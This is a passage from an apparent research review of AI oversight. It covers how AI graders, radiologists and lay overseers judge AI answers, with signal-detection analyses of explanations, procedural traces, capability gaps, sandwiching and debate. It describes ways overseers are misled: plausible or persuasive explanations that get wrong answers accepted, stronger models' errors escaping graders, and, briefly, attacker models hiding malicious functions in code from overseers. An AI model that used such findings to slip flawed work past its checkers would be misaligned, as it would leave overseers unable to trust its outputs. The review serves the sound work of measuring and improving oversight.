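Such cues can also affect training. Mahdavi and colleagues trained the smaller model on about 3,000 proofs from the corpus. On the harder competition proofs, the share of accepted proofs that were correct rose from 23% to 54%. On a balanced set of solutions with known final answers, however, the model accepted 17% of solutions with the right answer, down from 67%, and the share of accepted solutions that were right barely changed. Its d′ on that set fell from about 0.6 to 0.3. Training had made the model stricter but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Some of the extra rejections may have been justified, because a right answer can follow from a bad argument, but the researchers suspect that the model mainly learned to recognise poor style and missing justification.

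### How quickly the scores go out of date

On AdvancedMathBench, d′ rose from 0.8 for GPT-5.2 to 1.4 for GPT-5.5, and developers have since released stronger models than any tested in these benchmarks. The published rates are therefore a poor guide to how well the best current graders perform.

The proofs being graded also change. In LemmaBench, the best model's success rate rose from 12.3% to 40.8% in about nine months. If GPT-5 kept the false-acceptance rate estimated above and accepted every correct proof, this rise alone would cut the share of wrong proofs among those it accepts from 17% to about 3%. The share would be higher if the stronger model's remaining errors were harder to catch.

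## Experiments that hold the answer fixed and change the explanation

AI answers usually come with an explanation, and overseers read both. In ordinary data, it is hard to tell how much the explanation affects their verdict, because stronger models tend to write both better answers and clearer explanations. If overseers accept well-explained answers more often, they may be responding to the explanation or just to the better answer.

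Researchers can separate the effect of an explanation from the effect of the answer by showing an overseer the same question and answer with different accompanying text. The gold label also stays the same, so any systematic change in the verdicts must come from the text. AI graders suit this design because, unlike people, they have no memory of judging the answer before.

Adding an explanation to a fixed answer shows the combined effect of the explanation's plausibility, length and detail. To isolate plausibility, researchers need comparison texts that look like explanations but don't support the answer. They also need both correct and wrong answers to test whether overseers can tell them apart.

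In one 2026 experiment of this kind, explanations made AI graders more lenient, but in another that year, accounts of how the answer had been checked made them stricter.

### Plausible explanations and answers about images

JUPE, the benchmark in *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, uses questions about medical images, charts and pictures that tend to prompt false descriptions. GPT-5.4 mini, a small OpenAI model, answered 180 questions, getting 84 right, and wrote the explanations. Fourteen AI graders received the image, the question and the answer, but no answer key. Each returned one of four verdicts, from "definitely incorrect" to "definitely correct", and the researchers counted the lower two as rejections.

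Ordinary justifications were 80 to 100 words long and supported the answer whether or not it was correct. For a question about which country on a chart had the second-lowest income, the justification was that Pakistan's line ended lowest and Ethiopia's ended just above it. The researchers also tried the reasoning the model wrote with its answer, and rewrites using 41 persuasion techniques, such as threats and compliments. For comparison, they used explanations taken from other questions and uninformative text that could fit any image.

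The rates below are averages over the 14 graders, and the d′ and c values are calculated from those averages. A negative c means a bias toward accepting answers.

| Text with the answer | Wrong answers accepted | Correct answers rejected | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.6% | 23.3% | 0.54 | −0.46 |
| Ordinary justification | 70.3% | 12.6% | 0.61 | −0.84 |
| Reasoning written with the answer | 71.4% | 11.7% | 0.63 | −0.88 |
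| Persuasive rewrite | 70.1% | 12.6% | 0.62 | −0.84 |
| Empty text | 54.5% | 25.1% | 0.56 | −0.39 |
| Explanation of another answer | 25.5% | 54.0% | 0.56 | +0.38 |

With an ordinary justification, graders rejected 29.7% of the wrong answers, down from 42.4%. They also rejected fewer correct answers. The calculation for the first two rows is

no explanation: d′ = z(0.767) − z(0.576) = 0.729 − 0.192 = 0.54

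ordinary justification: d′ = z(0.874) − z(0.703) = 1.146 − 0.533 = 0.61

The threshold moved 0.38 toward acceptance, while discrimination hardly changed and was poor throughout.

Converting average rates to d′ gives a different result from averaging each grader's d′, because z is not linear. Without explanations, the mean of the 14 graders' d′ values is about 0.61, compared with 0.54 from the pooled rates. The changes are similar with either method. The researchers calculated the changes for each grader and report a mean shift of 0.39 toward acceptance and a mean rise of 0.04 in d′. Their 95% interval for the change in d′ runs from −0.16 to +0.26, which is wide relative to a starting value of about 0.6, so a moderate gain or loss in discrimination is still possible.

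Overall accuracy fell by less than two points, from 58.3%, because graders accepted more correct answers as well as more wrong ones, and the two effects nearly cancelled out. One grader, Gemma 3-27B, became more accurate while accepting more wrong answers. The effect on a benchmark score, measured as the share of answers accepted, would be much larger. Graders accepted 66.5% of all answers without explanations and 78.3% with ordinary justifications, although 46.7% were correct.

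Explanations also reversed confident verdicts. When graders had called a wrong answer "definitely incorrect" when it was shown without an explanation, they accepted it 36–39% of the time after a plausible explanation was added. They accepted it 10% of the time with empty text, so ordinary inconsistency between runs accounts for only a small part of these reversals.

Deliberate persuasion was no more effective than an ordinary justification. Across the 41 techniques, the amount of persuasive rhetoric did not correlate with the number of wrong answers that graders stopped rejecting. An instruction to avoid manipulative language would therefore probably do little to protect a grader.

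### Empty and mismatched explanations

The empty text consisted of general statements about examining the image and finding important visual elements. It moved the mean threshold 0.08 toward rejection, so the presence of explanation-like text alone doesn't account for the leniency. An explanation taken from another question in the same field moved all 14 graders toward rejection, by 0.95 on average.

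These comparisons suggest that graders become lenient when the text supports the particular answer in front of them. However, the borrowed and empty texts also differed from the plausible explanations in other ways. One borrowed text about disease in Tajikistan concluded that the answer was about 0.5, which would look like a mistake next to most other questions. Human raters also found the empty text less readable than the plausible explanations, rating it 3.2 out of 5 compared with about 4.7.

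Two graders, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna, did not become more lenient. Gemini rejected 67.7% of wrong answers with an ordinary justification, up from 61.5%. Empty text moved its threshold by almost the same amount, so the content of the justification seems to have had little effect. Luna became better at telling correct answers from wrong ones, with d′ rising by 0.50. But empty text raised its d′ by 0.29, so the justifications' content may explain less than half of the gain. On a separate set of questions about everyday photographs, Luna rejected slightly fewer wrong answers when they came with justifications.

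The researchers tried five one-sentence additions to the instructions with ten of the graders. These are the results for persuasive explanations:

| Instructions | Wrong answers rejected | Correct answers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| No explanation shown | 40.2% | 22.5% |
| Explanation, usual instructions | 24.4% | 11.3% |
| Be conservative about accepting | 30.4% | 14.3% |
| Work out your own answer first | 27.5% | 13.3% |
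| The explanation may bias you | 25.3% | 11.7% |
| The explanation may be persuasive | 25.2% | 11.2% |
| Summarise the explanation first | 24.2% | 11.8% |

The conservative instruction reversed about a third of the shift in threshold and left d′ at roughly 0.5. Its effect varied greatly between graders. Gemma 3-12B rejected 48.5% of wrong answers, up from 25.8%, but also 24.8% of correct ones, up from 9.8%. InternVL3.5-8B didn't improve. Warning graders about bias made almost no difference.

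### Explanations that contain useful evidence

The JUPE justifications supported every answer, so the presence of one gave graders little reason to trust an answer more. Other explanations may contain an error that exposes a wrong answer, or a calculation that confirms a right one. *Justified or Just Convincing?* (Zhu, Truong and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 40 competition mathematics problems. Three AI graders judged 55% of the answers correctly without an explanation and 85% with one.

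That gain partly reflects how the researchers chose the problems. They included equal numbers of cases that graders had judged rightly and wrongly from the answer alone, which kept the starting figure near 50%. The graders also reached 85% without an explanation when they could work through the problem before deciding. The 19 undergraduates in the study did no better with explanations, scoring 81% with them and 84% without. Explanations may therefore help mainly when an overseer hasn't worked through the problem independently.

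Explanations can also make people more lenient when they have no means of checking the answers. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) studied people under that restriction in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* and found that reasoning and after-the-fact explanations made them accept more AI answers, whether right or wrong.

### Accounts of checking and rejected correct work

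In *Beyond Accuracy*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) gave five AI graders 19 tasks in which an assistant recommends a restaurant. The user's request has several requirements, such as a low price, good food and good service. The grader sees the candidates, excerpts from customer reviews and the recommendation. Correct recommendations meet every requirement, and wrong ones fail exactly one. When a recommendation is wrong, the excerpts always include a review that shows the problem.

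The accompanying text, which the researchers call a procedural trace, describes how the assistant supposedly reached its recommendation. It had four levels:

- no trace;
- a four-step summary;
- a seven-step account that goes through each requirement and says the restaurant satisfies it;
- an eight-step account that also claims to have rechecked one requirement, which for a wrong recommendation is the one it breaks.

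The researchers also varied whether each review excerpt named the restaurant it described. Each grader judged every combination three times, which gave 4,551 usable judgements.

The graders almost never missed an error. They rejected 99.3% of wrong recommendations without a trace and all of them with either of the two longest traces. They named the requirement that the restaurant broke in 98.1% of these rejections. However, longer traces also led them to reject more correct recommendations:

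| Grader | Unnamed reviews, no trace → longest trace | Named reviews, no trace → longest trace |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 58% → 96% | 25% → 65% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 53% → 75% | 26% → 54% |
| Gemma 3-27B | 37% → 58% | 5% → 30% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 22% → 30% | No clear change |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 26% → 37% | No change |

Chen and colleagues say the two Claude models, the frontier models in the study, barely changed. Their false-rejection rates did rise by 8 and 11 points with unnamed reviews, but the study had only 19 tasks, so the data are also consistent with no effect.

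When reviews didn't name the restaurants, about 60% of the reasons graders gave for rejecting correct work were that they couldn't tell which restaurant a review described. Adding the names eliminated this complaint. About half of the remaining reasons were that no review confirmed a requirement. Most of the others cited real negative evidence, so some of the supposedly correct recommendations may have been debatable. That could raise the false-rejection rate at every level, but it wouldn't readily explain why the rate increased with the trace.

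Confidence scores were little help in detecting these errors in Qwen3-Next-80B, the worst-affected grader. Its reported confidence averaged 94.4 out of 100 when it wrongly rejected a recommendation and 94.9 when it rightly accepted one. Gemma's confidence was 15.7 points lower when it was wrong.

Chen and colleagues attribute the whole fall in accuracy to a change in threshold, because d′ didn't fall. For the pooled unnamed reviews, d′ was 2.42 without a trace and 2.68 with the longest trace. But detection was so close to 100% that these values depend heavily on the log-linear correction for perfect scores. Without a trace, graders missed about four of some 285 wrong recommendations, and with the longest trace they missed none. If the true detection rate was 99% throughout, d′ would have fallen from 2.6 to 2.1. The threshold clearly moved toward rejection, but the study can't show whether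 discrimination also changed.

The role of length is also uncertain. Most of the increase came between the four-step and seven-step traces, and the eight-step trace had no greater effect than the seven-step one. Chen and colleagues take this as evidence that claims of verification matter more than length. But the seven-step trace was both longer and more specific than the four-step one, and the experiment did not include neutral text of equal length to separate the effects of length and specificity.

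### The same formula with opposite signs

Acceptance increased in JUPE and rejection increased in the trace study, although both studies report that c became more negative, because they use opposite sign conventions for c.

*Sensitivity or Criterion?* states the usual rule that a positive c means reluctance to say "yes". In JUPE a "yes" is an acceptance, while Chen and colleagues treat a rejection as the "yes" because the grader is looking for errors. Their pooled c went from −0.94 to −1.58 with unnamed reviews, which in JUPE's convention is a move from +0.94 to +1.58, toward rejection. The choice of convention does not affect d′.

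### Which differences could explain the conflict

Different graders can't explain why the two experiments found opposite effects, because Gemma 3-27B took part in both and showed both effects. An ordinary justification lowered its false-rejection rate on image questions from 33.3% to 17.9%, while the longest trace raised that rate on restaurants from 37% to 58%. The choice of graders does affect the size of the shift, since Gemini 3.1 Pro changed little in JUPE and the Claude models changed little in the trace study.

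Graders were much better at the restaurant task than at the main JUPE questions, but good initial discrimination is evidently not enough to reverse the misleading effect of plausible text. The evidence comes from a separate JUPE set of everyday photographs, with 120 correct and 120 wrong answers judged by 12 graders. Without explanations, Qwen3-VL-32B had a d′ of 2.3, close to the pooled value in the trace study. An ordinary justification still moved its threshold about 0.5 toward acceptance and raised its false-acceptance rate from 18.3% to 34.2%.

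JUPE also includes 70 easy questions with deliberately wrong answers. The graders could answer 93.2% of these questions themselves, yet persuasive explanations lowered the rate at which they rejected the wrong answers from about 84% to 77%. This is further evidence that plausible text can mislead graders even on questions they can answer themselves. But the set has no correct answers, so it can't show whether the explanations changed how well the graders tell correct answers from wrong ones.

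**Images or text.** A grader may more easily resist a false explanation if the contradicting evidence is in words. *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality* (Tu, Ni and Bi, 2026) partly tests this using only text. Graders judged answers with and without the reasoning behind them. The table gives results for short factual questions, with the published figures converted into rates for correct and wrong answers. Graders were told to accept an answer only if they were certain.

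| Grader | Model that wrote the answer | Wrong accepted, without → with reasoning | Correct accepted, without → with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-8B | 50% → 86% | 84% → 96% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Qwen3-8B | 29% → 8% | 91% → 56% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | DeepSeek-V3.1 | 12% → 63% | 92% → 78% |
| GPT-4o | DeepSeek-V3.1 | 17% → 87% | 94% → 97% |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 became much stricter when it saw reasoning from a small model, but accepted far more wrong answers when it saw reasoning from DeepSeek-V3.1, so the presence of text alone doesn't make graders strict. DeepSeek-V3.1's reasoning shifted the grader's threshold and also made it worse at telling correct answers from wrong ones, with d′ falling from about 2.6 to 0.4.

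These graders had no document to check, so they had to rely on what they knew. In the restaurant task, graders could read the evidence against a wrong recommendation. The important difference may be whether graders have usable evidence, rather than whether it is an image or text. JUPE offers some support for this. When 11 graders saw blank images instead of the real ones, ordinary justifications moved the pooled threshold by 0.61 toward acceptance, compared with 0.48 with the real images. But the shift was still large with real images, and none of these studies gave graders the same evidence in both forms.

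A JUPE justification gives reasons for the answer, such as where a line ends on a chart, whereas a procedural trace consists mostly of statements that someone checked a requirement and found it satisfied, with no quotation from a review. The trace is therefore somewhat like the empty text in JUPE, which also moved graders toward rejection, though only slightly.

Each claim in a trace may also give the grader another opportunity to find fault. If a grader independently had a 10% chance of wrongly doubting each claim, and rejected an answer after any doubt, it would reject 27% of correct answers with three claims and 52% with seven. *Are Rationales Necessary and Sufficient?* (2026) describes a similar problem in models that detect misinformation. With more verification steps, they become biased toward calling information fake, because one adverse step tends to decide the verdict. This explanation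 fits the restaurant results, but Chen and colleagues didn't vary the number of claims separately from the length of the trace.

Chen and colleagues told graders that they were independent reviewers, that the assistant was sometimes wrong and that they should verify its claims. Graders also had to give a reason and cite evidence. Under the usual JUPE instructions, graders gave only a verdict, with the models' reasoning set as low as possible. When six JUPE graders reasoned before answering, justifications still raised their ratings of wrong answers, so reasoning alone doesn't reverse the shift. Telling graders to be suspicious might still change how they respond to a trace, even though the instructions were the same at every trace level.

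### An experiment that could settle the remaining questions

Charts would make a good test because researchers can give the same evidence as an image or as a table of numbers. They could pair each question with a correct answer and a near-miss, then show each answer alone, with a specific justification, with a list of claimed checks, and with neutral text of the same length. Every grader would judge every version twice, once with ordinary instructions and once with the suspicious ones.

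If justifications increased acceptance with the image but not with the table, the form of the evidence would be the likely cause of the conflict. If justifications increased acceptance and claimed checks increased rejection with both the image and the table, the difference between the two kinds of text would explain the conflict. A reversal that appeared only with the suspicious instructions would suggest that the instructions caused it. Varying the number of claimed checks while keeping the text the same length would test whether more claims create more doubt.

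The near-misses would have to be hard enough that graders accept some of them even without an explanation. If a grader accepted 85% of the correct answers and 30% of the wrong ones, using 100 of each per condition would give standard errors of about 0.1 for c and 0.2 for d′. That would be enough to detect threshold shifts as large as those in JUPE, but reducing the standard error of d′ to 0.1 would take about 400 of each.

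## Experiments that widen the gap between overseer and task

Many of the overseers in earlier experiments could have checked the answers themselves with enough time. Oversight is harder to do and to measure when a task is beyond the overseer's expertise. This can happen because the problem is harder, the generator (the model that writes the answers) is stronger, or the overseer knows less.

In practice, these changes tend to occur together. All three apply when a leading model attempts a research problem and someone from another field checks the result. Comparing that case with an easy one wouldn't show which change caused the extra mistakes, and so wouldn't show what to fix. A better-informed overseer may help if the current one knows too little, but may not help much if the generator's errors are hard for everyone to see.

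Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, separated the three by having 15 AI models answer the same problems and grade one another's answers. The models were GPT-4o and 14 open models with 2 to 72 billion parameters. The problems came from 12 benchmarks, with 2,347 in mathematics, 1,196 testing college-level knowledge and 901 testing reasoning in ordinary language.

Each of the 15 models attempted each problem 64 times. A model's success rate measured its ability, and the average success rate across models measured how easy a problem was. Without seeing the answer key, the graders then judged eight answers from each generator to each problem, half of them correct where possible. An answer counted as correct if its result matched the key, even if its reasoning was faulty.

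### Harder problems

As problems got harder, the graders rejected more of the correct answers, but their detection of wrong answers showed no clear trend. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of unreliable graders, reports that the false-rejection rate rose from 0.6% on the easiest quarter of the problems to 49.0% on the hardest.

The main explanation for false rejections is that graders often solve the problem themselves and compare answers. In one problem, Alice and Bob each have a bag of five balls, one in each of the same five colours. Alice moves a random ball to Bob's bag, then Bob moves a random ball to hers. The bags end up with the same contents if Bob picks one of the two balls that share a colour, a probability of 2/6, or 1/3. A small model got this right. GPT-4o, acting as grader, agreed that two of the six balls were favourable, but then decided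 that the answer should be 1/5 and rejected the solution. On the hard problems, the grader's own solution contained a mistake of this kind in 39.1% of false rejections.

A simple model shows why this affects correct answers most. Suppose a grader solves a problem with probability s and accepts only answers that match its own. When the grader and the generator are both wrong, they give the same wrong answer with probability m. Then

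share of correct answers accepted = s

share of wrong answers accepted = (1 − s) × m

| Problem | s | m | Correct accepted | Wrong accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy, open-ended | 90% | 5% | 90% | 0.5% |
| Hard, open-ended | 20% | 5% | 20% | 4% |
| Hard, three options | 20% | 50% | 20% | 40% |

On the hard open-ended problem, the grader rejects most correct answers. It also rejects nearly all wrong ones, because its own wrong answer rarely matches another model's, so it can correctly reject an answer without identifying the error. With three options, only two answers are wrong, so two wrong models agree about half the time, and the grader accepts wrong answers more often than correct ones.

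Zhou and colleagues saw this reversal on the hardest language questions, where balanced accuracy fell below the 50% expected from guessing, and they explain it in much the same way. On hard mathematics problems, balanced accuracy stayed around 65%. The statistical models described earlier did not settle whether overseers guess or are systematically misled when a task is too hard for them. These results suggest that it depends on the task, and that overseers are most at risk of being misled when there are few possible answers or when a misconception leads many people or models to the same wrong answer.

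### Stronger generators

A stronger generator had the opposite effect. Graders accepted slightly more of its correct answers but detected far fewer of its wrong ones. On mathematics, Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong answers from Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of the wrong answers from the stronger Qwen3-32B.

A shift in the grader's threshold is unlikely to explain all of this. If the grader accepted 95% of correct answers from both generators, its d′ fell from 2.1 to 0.7. Even if it accepted 99% of Qwen3-32B's correct answers, its d′ on that model's answers was only about 1.4.

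Zhou and colleagues attribute the change to the kinds of errors the models make. Weak models contradict themselves, make basic arithmetic mistakes or never give a final answer. One problem was to find the probability that two numbers, each chosen at random from the first six primes, have an even sum. Llama-3.1-8B correctly wrote that the sum is odd when exactly one of the numbers is 2, but then counted that case as even and concluded that the sum is always even. A grader can catch this contradiction without calculating anything. A stronger model is more likely to miss a case early and then reason consistently from there. The researchers used another AI model to classify 98,782 wrong answers and found that surface errors became rarer as generators became more capable.

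Faulty answer keys could produce a similar pattern. If the key is wrong, a strong model will often give the right answer, which counts as an error in the study, and a good grader will accept it. The comparison used only problems on which every generator had failed at least once in its 64 attempts, and faulty keys are probably more common among these than in the full set. But the keys would have to be very unreliable to explain a 51-point fall, and nearly all the graders showed the same trend.

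Checking therefore helps weak generators more than strong ones. On fairly easy mathematics problems, Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters was 10.3 points less accurate than the version with 27 billion. When the researchers kept only answers that GPT-4o had accepted, the gap shrank to 2.5 points.

### More capable graders

Graders that were better at solving problems were generally better at judging answers to them, but the strength of this relationship depended on how hard the problems were. On medium problems, the correlation between solving ability and balanced accuracy was above 0.9. On one group of hard mathematics problems, Qwen3-32B solved about 60% and Qwen2.5-72B about 40%, yet both had a balanced accuracy of around 70%.

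Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-32B both solved nearly all of the easiest problems, but their balanced accuracy when grading those problems differed by about 10 points. Evidently, a grader that can solve a problem can still miss the mistake in someone else's plausible solution.

Zhou and colleagues conclude that larger graders can't overcome some basic difficulties of verification. On the hardest problems, or when the generator was strong, GPT-4o improved answer selection little more than Qwen2.5-7B did. But even the best graders solved only about 60% of the hard mathematics problems, so this small difference may only reflect the range of models tested. A grader that could solve nearly all of those problems might do much better.

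The measured rates are out of date because the models are from 2024 and 2025 and most of them graded without extended reasoning. When the researchers tested two models that reason at length, harder problems also reduced their detection of wrong answers. The finding that difficulty mainly affects recognition of correct answers may therefore not hold for current graders, most of which reason before giving a verdict. The effect of a stronger generator persisted in the reasoning models and in a larger model with 235 billion parameters. Newer graders' performance still depends on which model wrote the answer, since both GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro did worst on Gemini's solutions in Hard2Verify.

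### Radiologists with different amounts of experience

Medicine allows researchers to vary a person's expertise while keeping the cases the same. In a 2023 experiment, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a breast image looks. Each image came with a rating that the radiologists believed was from a new AI product. The suggested rating was correct for the first ten images, to build trust, and wrong for 12 of the other 40. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in diagnosis, gives the results by experience:

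| Readers | Rated correctly with correct advice | Rated correctly with wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The three groups look almost equally good when the advice is correct. The difference appears only when the advice is wrong, so a test in which the AI was always right would not have shown it.

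We can roughly estimate discrimination from these figures by counting a correct rating with correct advice as accepting the advice, and a wrong rating with wrong advice as a false acceptance. This gives a d′ of about 0 for the inexperienced readers, 0.2 for the moderately experienced and 0.8 for the very experienced. The true values could be somewhat higher, because some readers given wrong advice may have chosen a wrong rating that the AI had not suggested.

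Sánchez warns against applying the figures to ordinary screening. The AI was simulated, its error rate of 12 in 40 was far above that of systems in clinical use, and no patient's care depended on the ratings. The comparison also doesn't show how the radiologists would have rated the same images without advice. The 12 images with wrong advice may have been harder to begin with.

In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (Kim, Schramm and colleagues, 2025), nine radiologists examined 20 brain scans for aneurysms (bulges in an artery), once with a commercial AI system and once without, at least four weeks apart. In half the scans, the AI had flagged something harmless. Inexperienced readers were certain there was no aneurysm in 63.3% of the flagged places without AI, but in only 23.3% with it. For very experienced readers, the figure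 was 63.3% both with and without AI.

The inexperienced readers also gained the most from the AI. They found every aneurysm with its help, up from 69% without it. The share of healthy patients they correctly cleared fell from 81% to 66%, though this drop could be due to chance. Advice can therefore improve a less able overseer's overall performance and still mislead them when it is wrong.

Very experienced readers resisted false advice completely in this study but not in the mammogram experiment. With only three readers in each group, Kim and colleagues could have missed a moderate effect. The tasks also differ in how easy the advice is to check. An AI that marks a spot on an artery shows the reader where to look, while a suggested BI-RADS rating is a conclusion about the whole image. Sánchez proposes that AI helps most when its output is easy to check, though none of the studies in the review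 tested this directly.

### Sandwiching

Experts could still label the cases in the radiologists' task. Sandwiching, which the researcher Ajeya Cotra proposed in 2021 and Anthropic used in 2022, also relies on experts for labels. It uses tasks on which a model knows more than its overseers but less than the experts.

The overseers try to find the right answers with the model's help, using whatever method the researchers want to test. They cannot consult the experts, whose answers serve as gold labels at the end. If the overseers come close to the experts' accuracy, the method has made up for some of the knowledge the overseers lack.

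In Anthropic's 2022 experiment, people who could chat with a language model answered difficult questions more accurately than either the model alone or unaided people. Those who used the model reported strategies such as cross-examining it, which suggested that they had learned to judge its claims.

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, reanalyse the data and propose the simpler explanation that people may have answered when they knew the answer and deferred to the model when they didn't. In an earlier version of the study, *Confirmation bias* (2025), they report that people who had more than one exchange with the model were significantly less likely to answer factual exam questions correctly. The same pattern appeared in a replication.

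A person who defers to the model whenever they don't know the answer can score higher than either would alone, without any skill at judging the model's answers. Suppose a person knows the answers to 40% of a set of four-option questions, and the model is right 70% of the time whether or not the person knows the answer. Alone, the person scores 55%, with 40% from knowledge and 15% from guessing. If they defer on everything they don't know, they score 40% + 0.6 × 70%, or 82%, but they accept every wrong answer the model gives on those questions.

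The advantage disappears as the model improves. If the model knows everything the person knows and answers 90% of the other questions correctly, the model alone and the pair both score 94%, and the person catches none of the model's errors.

The reanalysis doesn't prove that people used this strategy. They probably talked longer with the model about questions they found hard, which would link long conversations to wrong answers even if the conversations helped. Assigning the number of exchanges at random would separate these explanations.

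Overseers can also score higher by deferring to the AI. Sánchez describes a trial in which 50 physicians worked through complex cases, half of them with access to GPT-4. The median score was 76% with access and 74% without, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. A physician who had copied GPT-4's answers would have outscored most colleagues without overseeing the model.

### Confidence in wrong answers

Recchia and colleagues also ran two new experiments in which participants knew that the model was usually but not always right. For the first, they recruited 192 people and chose two-option questions that were hard without specialist knowledge. GPT-4 answered 75% of the questions correctly. Half the participants read the model's arguments for both options before chatting with it, and the other half went straight to the chat.

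Reading both arguments made people more accurate when the model was wrong, but not overall. This is possible because the model was right three times as often as it was wrong, so a 3-point loss on its correct answers would cancel out a 9-point gain on its wrong ones. Such a change may mean only that people have become more willing to reject the model's answer. An ordinary test, where most answers are correct, would not show this benefit, which could be valuable if accepting a wrong answer does serious harm.

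In the other experiment, participants researched the model's long answers online, and half of them also had research guidance from the model. The guidance made no overall difference. After their research, both groups were more confident in the answers, including the wrong ones. Recchia and colleagues suggest that a cause is confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes. They limit their conclusions to these simple methods and don't claim that scalable oversight in general fails.

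### Why accuracy rewards deference

Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025) criticize this research more broadly in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*. They imagine an overseer who always believes the model. Because current models are usually truthful, this overseer would be more accurate than a weak overseer who tries to check, even though its signal detection sensitivity (d′) would be 0.

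Their alternative compares how well a model would do by arguing for the true answer and for the false one:

score difference = ln(belief in the true answer when the model argues for it) − ln(belief in the false answer when the model argues for that)

If the overseer gives probabilities of 0.8 and 0.6 in the two cases, the difference is ln(0.8) − ln(0.6), or about 0.29. If the overseer always believes the model, both probabilities are 1 and the score is 0, so this measure, like d′, gives no credit for accepting everything. Researchers using it must make the model argue for false answers, so they have to assume that a model told to mislead behaves like one that misleads for its own reasons.

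### A model of the capability gap

Sandwiching usually tests one gap between overseer and model. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to describe how success changes as the gap grows. They treat oversight as a contest and give AI models separate ratings as overseers and as opponents, on the Elo scale used in chess. The probability that the overseer wins is

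P = 1 / (1 + 10^((opponent's rating − overseer's rating)/400))

This is the Rasch model on a different scale, with the opponent's rating in place of the item's difficulty. An overseer has a 50% chance of winning against an opponent with the same rating, and about a 9% chance against one rated 400 points higher.

They then relate these ratings to a model's general ability with a line that is flat at both ends. Below some level of ability, a model is too weak to play the game at all. Above that level, its rating rises with ability until further gains bring no benefit. If opponents gain more from extra ability than overseers do, oversight gets harder as both improve, even if the difference in their general ability stays the same.

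The slopes varied greatly between tasks. In debates on general-knowledge questions, stronger judges did better, but stronger debaters were no better at misleading them. When models hid malicious functions in programs, attackers gained more from ability than overseers did, mainly because stronger attackers wrote more malicious code that worked. They were no better at hiding working code. A win rate also doesn't show whether an overseer got better at telling good work from bad or only changed its threshold, so the model can't predict false-acceptance and false-rejection rates separately.

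### Debate as a way to restore discrimination

In debate, AI models argue for opposing positions and a less capable overseer decides which position is right. Debate is meant to make false claims easier to spot, because an opponent points out what is wrong with them. The usual comparison is consultancy, in which the overseer hears from only one model.

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) tested a version of debate in which one copy of a strong model proposed an answer, another copy agreed or disagreed with it, and a weaker model judged the answer. In the consultancy condition, the proposer defended its answer without a critic. The tasks were programming problems and visual logic puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, and a computer can check the answers to both.

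The table shows how much debate improved the judges' macro-F1, the average of separate F1 scores for identifying correct and wrong answers. It also shows how often judges who reached the right verdict had done some checking themselves.

| Strong model and judge | Task | Change in macro-F1 | Judges who checked, consultancy → debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | +14.0 | 99% → 98% |
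| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 | 88% → 91% |
| Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 | 100% → 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Programming | +1.4 | 82% → 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Programming | −0.2 | 67% → 53% |

In the three pairs that benefited, the judges' false-acceptance rate fell by 7.3 to 10.0 points while their false-rejection rate stayed roughly the same. A stricter threshold alone would have raised false rejections, so the judges had become better at telling correct answers from wrong ones.

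In the pairs that benefited, the critic classified answers better than the unaided judge did, and the judge treated the critic's objections as claims to check. In the other pairs, the critic had no clear advantage, and the judge checked less once a critic was present. Five pairs are too few to establish a general rule, and the first gain in the table shrank to 7.3 points when the judge had simpler instructions.

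More rounds of argument added almost nothing after the critic's opening statement. In the successful pairs, the judge's score ended up within 3 points of the critic's. Debate therefore seems to have raised the judge to about the critic's level but no further. Since the critic was a copy of the model that wrote the answer, the judge would probably still miss errors that this model can't recognise.

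Earlier debate experiments had mixed results. According to Elasky and colleagues, debate helped most when the debaters could quote from a text the judge couldn't see, and less when the judge could see it. Some of the early gains may therefore have come from giving the judge missing evidence.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested debate on people. The questions were about little-known scientific and technological developments, such as research on mirror life, hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules. About half the participants began with a false general belief about the topic. Participants chose between two statements, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again.

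The share of judges who chose correctly rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after the debate. Among people who instead questioned a single AI adviser, it fell from 51.3% to 48.8%. The gain from debate is statistically significant, but because so many people started with false beliefs, a debate that only made them choose at random would have raised accuracy to 50%. The percentages imply about 92 judges, which gives a 95% interval of roughly 47% to 67% for accuracy after the debate. Because that interval includes 50%, the experiment shows that debate moved people toward the correct answer on average, but not that they ended up better than chance. A score of 57.6% when choosing between two options corresponds to a d′ of only about 0.3.

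Combining several people's judgements worked better. When the researchers weighted votes by confidence, group accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%. Across the debate and group experiments, judgements made after a debate were 61.3% accurate overall, while the most confident 27.6% of them were 75.0% accurate.

The results for AI judges were less consistent than the study's title suggests. Without any instructions about what to believe, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8% to 90.4%, while three other leading models changed little. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though this drop could be due to chance. These judges were already right on most questions, so their accuracy had less room to rise and more room to fall than people's did.

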